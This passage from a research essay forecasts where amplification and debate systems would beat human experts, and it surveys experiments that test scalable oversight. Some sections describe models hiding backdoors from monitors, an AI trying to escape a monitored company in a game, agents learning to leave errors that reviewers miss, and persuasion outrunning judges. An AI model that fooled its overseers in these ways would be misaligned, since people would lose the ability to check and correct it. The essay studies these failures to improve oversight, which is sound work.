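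This slightly resembles amplification, since a person chose the approach and a model filled in parts that the person could not. But in amplification the overseer has to judge the helpers' answers, and here Lean checked them. The proof is therefore strong evidence that exact feedback is valuable, but hardly any evidence about human oversight. Lean confirms only that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, so people still had the small task of checking that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Many mathematicians can do that, but in a new field with unfamiliar definitions, there might be very few who can.

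The training of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is closer to iterated amplification. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, in *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), reports that researchers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained the system by reinforcement learning, as with the board-game program AlphaZero. While working on a problem, AlphaProof also generated millions of similar problems and learned from solving them. Together with a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Much as in amplification and distillation, a network learns from a stronger solver's results, but a proof checker takes the overseer's place.

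The best reason to doubt the forecast for mathematics is that proving theorems is only part of the subject. A system trained to write proofs that pass Lean's checks might prove almost any theorem it is given and still be poor at choosing which theorems are worth proving.

Software has no complete equivalent of Lean, so a lot depends on the tests. Translating a program from one programming language to another is a favourable case because developers can run both versions on the same input and check the new version's output against the old one's.

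Directing a model to rewrite a program faster than any one person could resembles amplification. But the rewrite is judged by whether it behaves like the old program, so its success is little evidence that a judge's opinions could train such a model. The forecast is most likely to fail on requirements that no test covers, such as whether a program is secure against an attack nobody has thought of, or whether customers wanted it.

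### Reading widely and predicting events

An AI system that splits up the reading should beat a specialist at finding everything 10,000 papers report about a drug. Whether it also draws better conclusions depends on how the findings relate to one another. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that even correct pieces of research can add up to an overconfident assessment. Its online version adds that debate may not prevent this, because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

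Suppose the odds of a drug working start at 1 to 1, and each of five papers doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to $2^5$, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If all five analysed the same patients, the correct odds may be only 2 to 1, or 67%. A worker who reads one paper cannot see the overlap, so someone has to think to ask about it. The question is easy to split up once someone asks it, which is why the table forecasts that the system will match specialists on conclusions rather than do worse. That forecast would be too optimistic if overlaps usually take a form that nobody thinks to ask about, such as five laboratories that learned the same faulty technique from one teacher.

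In forecasting, the time until the answer arrives matters most. To learn that someone's probabilities are off by an amount δ, when the events really happen with frequency *p*, takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{4\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

resolved questions. If a model keeps saying 70% about events that happen 60% of the time, about 96 outcomes will reveal it. Questions about next month supply these within weeks. Questions about the next decade take ten years, and a single war or recession may settle dozens of them at once, so they count for much less than 96 separate outcomes.

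Splitting a question helps somewhat, since workers can look up how often similar events happened before and estimate each condition separately. The main reason to doubt the forecast is that skill at short-range questions may carry over to long-range ones. Studies that train at one level of difficulty and test at another suggest that this benefit would shrink as questions look further ahead, but they used exam questions rather than predictions.

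### Would it have found relativity?

A participant in a course on AI alignment doubted that twenty physicists, given the problems of Einstein's day, would ever have come up with relativity. If they would not, a system built by amplification might be poor at large leaps in scientific understanding. One reply was that a thousand physicists are more likely than twenty to include one with the right idea. A developer could run many slightly altered copies of a model until one produced the insight, then train the next model on that insight.

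If each attempt independently has a chance *q* of producing the idea, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance (*q*) of finding the right idea, twenty attempts give a 2% chance of finding it at least once, a thousand give 63% and five thousand give 99%. More attempts therefore help, but if one in fifty produces an attractive theory that is wrong, five thousand attempts yield about five copies of the right idea and a hundred attractive mistakes. The system then has to tell them apart, so success depends mainly on how early anyone can recognise a good concept. Copies of one model are also far from independent, and an idea foreign to the model may have a *q* of practically zero for every copy.

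Calculations can show the value of some concepts. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades, though Einstein took about eight years to develop his first idea into a theory that could do this. When a computer can score ideas immediately, generating many and keeping the best already works. Dong-A Ilbo describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes many candidate solutions as code and learns from the best 10% over tens of thousands of rounds. Across 67 mathematical problems, it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and sometimes improved on them.

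These systems may do better than the table suggests. The strongest reason is that a model may have the needed insight in a single call, without splitting the problem into parts. Claude found steps that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. If models can do this in physics or biology, amplification's weakness at inventing concepts matters less, and the main difficulty becomes evaluating the results.

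### Understanding people

The main constraint on social reasoning is training signal, as in Rohin Shah's example of a network that sees too few social situations. Dai made a related point about human values. People partly inherit a sense of what others care about and refine it over a lifetime, by a process nobody understands well enough to copy. An amplified system would have to improvise a method, which might work much less well.

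Christiano answered that any of thousands of other abilities might also fail to carry over into machine learning, including negotiating treaties, foreseeing problems five years ahead and noticing that somebody is about to do something dangerous. Dai thought that planning and historical records could replace many of these abilities, but that understanding values was special because planning depends on it. Christiano aimed more modestly for an AI that could discuss this weakness sensibly and act with its limits in mind.

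Their exchange concerned systems that start with little knowledge of people. Models trained on millions of novels, letters and arguments start with much more, which is the best reason to think the forecast is too pessimistic. The forecast should be more accurate for questions about particular people. For example, a manager who has worked with two colleagues for years knows why they stopped speaking, which a model can't learn from its training text.

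### Ethics and philosophy

Dai expected philosophy to lag for two reasons. Scientists have experiments, simulations and real-world results to keep them from going badly wrong, but philosophers have nothing comparable, so developers can push AI much harder in technical fields. Companies may also neglect philosophical ability because customers pay more for technical skill.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compared philosophy with debate. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, but there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every philosophical dispute. He divided philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and updating some hidden mental state that changes how a person does both. A model might learn from human judgments how to evaluate arguments, but there are few examples of people having new philosophical ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state.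 A developer could train only the evaluator and search for the arguments it scores highest, but Dai saw no way to be confident that the results would be good.

Rohin Shah disagreed at the time. He expected AI to have roughly the same profile of abilities as people, because developers would produce it by a process similar to the one that produced people. If anything, he thought AI might do relatively better at philosophy than at technology, since a lot of philosophy is freely available in writing while most technology needs slow experiments. He also thought people are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

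Since then, progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers, as Dai expected. Long reasoning tripled one model's score in competition mathematics but hardly changed its score in open-ended writing. Shah also argued, more narrowly, that if training has to rely on human reasoning, as in iterated amplification, the lack of ground truth is a reason for pessimism about philosophy but doesn't clearly favour technology. This evidence doesn't test that claim, which may be true of pure amplification. But a real developer would add automatic checks wherever they existed, and that would again favour technology over philosophy.

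The philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, argues that philosophy is a science and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, philosophy poses no special barrier to these systems. But sciences can differ a good deal in how easily people can find errors, and nobody has built a tool that checks ethical arguments the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

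*Can AI do philosophy?*, written for the research group Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes the most detailed case for optimism. The post rates current models as worse at philosophy than PhD students but better than most undergraduates. It gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. In one of its plans, which resembles scalable oversight, philosophers grade an AI on the quality of its reasoning, whether or not they agree with its conclusions. The improved AI then grades the next one, and so on.

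Amplification or debate could work in philosophy if people can recognise better philosophy than they could write themselves. This seems true up to a point, and it is the strongest objection to the table's forecast. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the process might not converge on any particular view, since an ideal Kantian may reason no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian. Graders may also share mistakes. If they all find the same bad argument impressive, training will reward each new model for producing more like it.

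Another plan in the post, from Carl Shulman, is to train several systems with different rules of reasoning, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those systems about philosophy. This is a clever way to use a training signal from other domains, but a preference for simple theories may help in physics and be irrelevant in ethics. A system that starts with the wrong moral intuitions may also reach wrong conclusions even if its reasoning is flawless.

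*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, notes that its protocol would also return no answer on questions without stable arguments. The system it describes would handle research questions and exclude value judgments. In the discussion of the sketch, Irving compared the situation to physics before Einstein. People could use Newton's laws safely within the range where they had tested them, and debaters may find it easier to agree on where that range ends than to establish the theory that replaces Newton's. This limits what the system can do, and Irving accepts that the approach would fail if competing with rival AI systems required the better theory.

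Christiano was less worried. He guessed that philosophical mistakes would do modest damage over the next century of subjective time, and thought Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would help. But he accepted that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds of progress. In Forethought's 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai was still asking whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag behind their skill at coding and science. How well a system does at philosophy depends mostly on the judge's competence. An ordinary judge can tell whether a philosophical argument contradicts itself, so the system should do well at that, but nobody can say who would be competent to judge which of two consistent moral views is right.

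### Six months of work

A long project combines most of these difficulties. Parts of it can be divided into subtasks, but a discovery in month four may show that the work in month two should have been done differently. Late feedback is the deciding factor, because in six months a developer can evaluate millions of short programs but perhaps a few hundred finished projects.

The obvious remedy is to have people review the work as it goes along. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training against reviewers leaves the mistakes concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. If an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, they miss two or three obvious errors and 40 subtle ones.

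| | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against reviewers | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| After the agent learns to avoid all the obvious errors | 10 | 40 |

Reviewers report over 80% fewer errors, so the project looks far better, but they miss about as many as before. The argument concerned research on AI alignment, but it applies wherever reviewers cannot check the final result directly. The alignment safety case sketch adds that debate about the finished work might miss harm that a system does through many steps that each look harmless, or through claims that are true but subtly misleading.

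The forecast for long projects could easily be too pessimistic about the system. In a long code rewrite, for example, engineers can test each piece as soon as it is ready. If most long projects consist of short pieces with good tests, the system will outperform humans on them as well. Designing a new drug or reforming a school is less likely to consist of such pieces.

### Persuasion ahead of judgment

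Persuasion has the best training signal of any social skill. A developer can ask people what they think before and after a conversation and reward the model for the change, without knowing what is true. In the reading-comprehension experiments, stronger consultants were already better at winning judges over to wrong answers. Debate also rewards a model directly for convincing a judge, so it is unlikely to make the model less convincing.

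The danger is that persuasion improves faster than the judge's ability to check claims. In an example with made-up acceptance rates, a judge hears claims of which 60% are true.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of all claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately persuasive system | 80% | 40% | 64% | 75% |
| Very persuasive system | 95% | 90% | 93% | 61% |

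The judge now accepts almost every claim, so acceptance barely raises the probability that a claim is true above the initial 60%. A developer who measured approval would still report a great success. The training signal is also almost gone, because false claims receive nearly as much reward as true ones.

This problem is worse if a system's abilities are uneven. A system that is far better than humans at persuasion but worse at ethics could defend a mediocre moral view better than anyone could attack it. Persuasive skill would do little harm in mathematics, because Lean rejects false steps however well they are argued. It is most dangerous in domains where the table shows that errors are hard to find and judges are unreliable, which are also where people will most want advice they cannot check. Dai wanted AI systems that could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and saw no way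 to build them without understanding philosophical reasoning much better.

Each new generation of models also reduces the human judge's advantage in knowledge. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and found that the judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. A judge who once caught a false medical claim from memory may soon have to rely on the arguments alone.

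In a debate, at least, an equally skilled opponent argues the other side. If the judge can check the points they disagree on, much of the persuasion may cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. Otherwise, the judge will tend to favor the side whose case sounds better.

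## Tests that could check the forecasts

Most of these forecasts are inferences from experiments on the parts of amplification and debate. Checking them would require comparing a whole system with people in many domains. *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* lists testing debate and factored cognition among 30 questions that probably need expertise from other fields. Researchers have since developed several kinds of test that a full study could use.

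### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which a model could do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written, and experts then check the results. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training have to get a language model to give only good medical advice. The model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor could read, but also a lot of outdated research and bad advice from social media.

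The non-experts are in the same position everyone would face with a model more capable than any person, except that someone can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind, using a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. The two tasks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, the reading test from the early debate experiments, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it. Participants just talked to the model, so the experiment is a baseline for amplification and debate rather than a test of either.

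| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The expert score for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would get, and the expert score for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. On both tasks, individuals using the model closed roughly 40% of the gap between the model's score and the expert score.

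The experiment was easier than real oversight in that participants saw the right answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one of the five participants in each task, who had outscored the model without its help. Most worryingly, the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but about 16 of those answers were wrong.

People can also beat the model without checking anything it tells them. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, and so scores 55%. If the model is right 66% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, the person can score about 80% by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This probably explains part of the 2022 gain, since Recchia and colleagues found in their re-analysis that people who exchanged more than one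 message with the model were less likely to get an MMLU question right.

In a later study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Participants got 73% right with the suggestions and 74% without, so their research did no better than accepting every GPT-4 answer would have. A sandwiching test therefore needs to include accepting every model answer as a baseline.

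*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software, with non-experts who can't fully specify what they want or check the code. It measures success by how close their results come to what expert supervision would achieve.

A successful sandwiching test would show that a method lets people get good work from a model that knows more than they do. It can't show this for a model that knows more than the experts, because then nobody can grade the results. Leading models have now passed the estimated expert score of 90% on MMLU, so the 2022 experiment would no longer work with them on those questions. For models beyond expert level, Cotra suggested giving AI help to both novices and experts and comparing the models that each group trains. If the help works, the overseer's expertise should hardly matter, so the two models should behave alike. But they would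 also behave alike if both groups fell for the same mistakes.

### Oversight across a capability gap

Another approach is to vary the gap in strength between the overseer and the model and look for a trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight. One was debate, with the judge as overseer. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

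They rated the players with Elo, the rating system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer who is 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared each model's skill in a game with its general ability, *g*. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, then rise steadily, then level off when more ability no longer helps:

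$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \leq g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \geq g_2 \end{cases}$$

The full shape appeared in a simple counting game that some models played perfectly. The slope α varied a lot across the oversight games. Debate judges improved with general ability, but debaters won about as often whatever their ability. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained much more from ability than monitors did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker models.

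A set of such curves, one for each domain, amounts to a capability profile. At any level of general ability, the curves give the system's skill in every domain. To compare it with people, some people have to play too, which none did in these experiments. If people's rating in a domain is *R(d)*, the system reaches human level when its general ability is

$$g_d = g_1 + \frac{R(d)-E_{\text{low}}}{\alpha}$$

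Suppose that people are rated 1,200 in two domains, and that an AI system's skill in both starts rising from 800 when its general ability reaches 1,000. The system reaches human level at a general ability of 1,400 if the slope is 1, and at 2,000 if the slope is 0.4. An obstruction would appear in the data as a curve that levels off below 1,200, so that the system never reaches human level.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how likely nested oversight is to succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Iterated amplification relies on a similar chain. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. For example, suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, each of those points adds one point of skill in the game, and overseers have a 400-point advantage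 in the game over opponents of equal general ability.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, and the chain still fails two times in three.

Engels and colleagues used the curves for the real games to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points: 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect oversight, debate scores about 0.03 and the others between 0.09 and 0.14. These figures therefore give no reason to prefer debate, although Elasky and colleagues cite its success rate as the highest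 among the protocols tested. The opponents were also deceptive only because they were instructed to be.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight even when guessing isn't a problem. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI says. Current models usually argue for the right answer when they are free to choose, so this judge would provide no oversight but still be more accurate than most weak judges who try to think for themselves.

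They propose measuring how much an AI gains by being honest. The researcher runs the same protocol twice, with the AI arguing for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of $p_{\text{true}}$ in the first case and $p_{\text{false}}$ in the second, the score is

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who always believes the AI scores 0. The same calculation works for acceptance rates. In the earlier persuasion example, the moderately persuasive system (80% of true claims accepted and 40% of false ones) scores 0.69, and the very persuasive one (95% and 90%) scores only 0.05.

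Researchers can calculate this score separately for each domain to show where training would reward the truth and where it would mostly reward being convincing. They can also check whether the score rises or falls as the AI gets better at persuasion. In a small demonstration on 100 school mathematics problems, debate rewarded honesty the most, and rewarded it more when the debaters were more persuasive. Consultancy rewarded honesty less than basing the AI's reward only on the judge's opinion before hearing any argument. The demonstration used only one judge model, so it mainly shows that the measure is usable. Like Engels and colleagues' games, the method relies on models that lie on request, and a model that had learned to lie through training might lie better.

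### When there is no answer key

The score for honesty still requires someone to know the true answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting an answer as correct if no critic can show that it is wrong. One model writes a question and answers it, and all the other models look for errors in that answer. If no criticism is upheld, the other models answer the question, and the first model looks for errors in their answers. Each criticism has to identify something specific that a person could check, such as a counterexample or a false step. Models not involved in the dispute vote on whether the criticism is valid, and if the vote isn't unanimous, people decide.

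Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. The human part took about 90 hours. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on ordinary mathematics competitions. This is encouraging, but the four strongest models scored close together, so it mainly shows that the method can separate strong models from weak ones. The rankings hardly changed when GPT-3.5 settled the disputes, although it was the worst of the eight at answering the questions. In mathematics, at least, checking a specific criticism is much easier than solving the problem.

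An answer that survives may still be wrong. When Marro and colleagues compared surviving answers to the same question, about 4% of the pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong.

This becomes a serious problem when comparing domains, because critics are better at finding errors in some than in others. The rates below are made up.

| | Answers that are wrong | Errors that critics catch | Answers that survive |
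|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| Business strategy | 50% | 20% | 90% |

The system appears to be better at strategy, where it is wrong half the time. A researcher could correct for this by planting known errors and counting how many the critics find. If critics catch a share *c* of the errors and a share *s* of the answers survive, the share of wrong answers is

$$w = \frac{1-s}{c}$$

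which gives 20% and 50% again. This assumes that critics find planted errors about as easily as natural ones, which would be hard to verify in a domain like strategy. Marro and colleagues recommend their method only where most errors have a short, checkable proof.

Agreement is an even weaker substitute for an answer key. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested two families of models on four sets of finance questions and found that 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 80%. A test that treated consistent answers as correct would have missed these errors.

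*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict what other models will answer. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, answering honestly and informatively is the best strategy. It also reports that the method becomes more resistant to deception as the gap between the strong model and the weaker ones widens, which would be very useful if it holds in many domains. But peer prediction may not catch a mistake that all the models make.

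### A study of ten domains

A full test of the forecasts could combine several of these methods. Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions that no model has seen, varied formats, and an outside auditor for both the questions and the results. The researchers running the test would also publish a ranking of the domains before collecting any data.

Two of the ten domains in the forecasts don't fit into such a study. Ethics has no answer key, and a single long project would take six months. The forecasts differ between kinds of software work and between kinds of literature synthesis, so splitting each of these two domains in two brings the number back to ten.

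| Predicted rank | Domain | Example of a question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long exact procedures | What tax is due on this invoice, under a 300-page code written for the study? | A program |
| 2 | Proof-based mathematics | Prove this unpublished theorem | Lean |
| 3 | Searching the literature | Which of these 500 papers report a certain side effect? | An exhaustive search beforehand |
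| 4 | Software to a specification | Write a program that does this | Hidden tests |
| 5 | Persuasion | Convince a stranger of a surprising but true claim | The stranger's opinion before and after |
| 6 | Short-range forecasting | Will this happen within a month? | Waiting a month |
| 7 | Drawing conclusions from the literature | Which treatment did better in a large, unpublished trial? | The trial |
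| 8 | Deciding what software to build | Which of these features did customers keep using? | A company's private records |
| 9 | New scientific concepts | What explains this strange result? | An unpublished explanation that later experiments supported |
| 10 | Social reasoning | Why did this person turn down a colleague's request? | The person's private account |

The order of neighbouring domains is partly a guess, but publishing it in advance prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the results.

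Four groups have an hour to answer each question: experts, non-experts without AI help, the system under test, and the bare model. If experts cost $100 an hour and non-experts $25, the system under test consists of a non-expert overseer and $75 of computing, so it costs the same as an expert. The bare model gets $100 of computing, which can be spent on longer reasoning or on many attempts and a vote to choose the answer. For social reasoning, the experts are people who know those involved.

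The bare model gets more computing than the system because *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) allows researchers to credit a method with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the resources being compared. *PACE* lists six such resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. No study can match all six, so researchers have to choose which ones to match before they see the results.

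*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at choosing experiments in AI research, is a good model for setting up the expert group. Its 24 researchers spent between 4 and 16 hours reading about the field before they started. At least two attempted each task, with equal limits on time and computing and the same AI model to write their code. *TasteVal* uses the best attempt as its standard. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts averages about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Whether the system comes out ahead could therefore depend on whether it is compared with a typical expert or the best one, and testers must also make that choice in advance.

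To tell an accuracy of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

judgments. For 60% and 70%, this comes to about 350 per group in each domain. For 60% and 65%, it is nearly 1,500. These numbers assume that the judgments are independent. If each person answers ten questions in a domain, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the study needs 45% more.

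Smaller studies can easily miss real effects. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one claim helps people judge a related claim. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58% among about 90 people, but a rise of that size could easily be due to chance. The larger study, with 350 judgments per group in ten domains, would cost about $1.1 million at the prices above. For comparison, Recchia and colleagues' freelancers earned at least $89,000 in total.

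In each domain, Δ(*d*) is the system's accuracy minus the experts'. The questions should be hard enough that experts get 60% to 80% of them right, since neither side can show an advantage on questions that everyone gets right. The researchers then compare the predicted ranking with the actual one. If $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of domain *i*, the rank correlation for ten domains is

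$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum D_i^2}{10\,(10^2-1)}$$

A correlation of about 0.65 is enough to count as better than chance. Large ranking errors lower it most. Swapping the first and sixth domains in an otherwise perfect ranking gives a correlation of 0.70, while swapping the first and last gives 0.02. Sampling error will also shuffle the measured ranking somewhat. With 350 judgments per group, two domains need to differ by about ten percentage points before their order is reliable.

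A high correlation would support the forecasts but not necessarily the reasons for them, because the bare model may be strong in the same domains. So the researchers should also rank the domains by how much they expect the system to improve on the bare model. Literature search should be near the top because the work divides easily into parts, and persuasion should be near the bottom because dividing the work hardly helps. If the bare model's scores predict the system's profile as well as the theory does, then knowing how amplification and debate work has not improved the forecasts.

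### Misleading results

Gains from extra computing are easy to mistake for gains from the method. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked the results of *Debate or Vote* (2025), in which "debate" means that copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, with no judge. A discussion among five copies got 71.5% right, compared with an average of 67.0% for a single run and 74.7% for a majority vote among five copies that never communicated. Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a group of agents beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline could also make several attempts. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that discussion among small models did no better than a vote among nine independent answers.

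None of this counts against debate before a judge, which has a different purpose, but studies of it need the same control. A study that trains the system also needs a copy of the model trained for just as long by ordinary methods. Otherwise, the extra training alone could explain the improvement.

Hiding a text from the overseer creates a gap in information, and the results may reveal little about a gap in skill. If non-lawyers can't see a contract, the test measures how well the debaters pass on what is in it. To find out whether debate helps non-lawyers judge a legal argument, researchers have to show them the whole contract. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created a gap by giving only the AI a calculator, but a judge could close it by using the calculator on a phone.

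If a model saw some of the test questions in training, its scores would rise more in some domains than in others. The web has many exam questions in mathematics and programming but few private accounts of why somebody turned down a colleague. Memorised answers would therefore raise scores mostly in domains where the forecasts already put the system ahead, so the scores could correlate well with the forecasts even if the theory were wrong. The researchers could detect this by adding some old public questions and checking whether the system does much better on them than on the new ones.

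Testing a method with weak models instead of human overseers costs less, but the results can be misleading. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped people but did little for most of the weaker models, so researchers who tested only models would probably have concluded that debate doesn't work. Artificially limiting people can mislead in a similar way. A reader given five minutes can't finish a story but would understand it with more time, whereas more time wouldn't be enough for a novice to understand a proof in unfamiliar mathematics.

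Overseers may also carry over what they learn from one debate to the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by letting each person judge only one debate, but doing the same in the ten-domain study would require 3,500 overseers instead of 350 who each answer ten questions.
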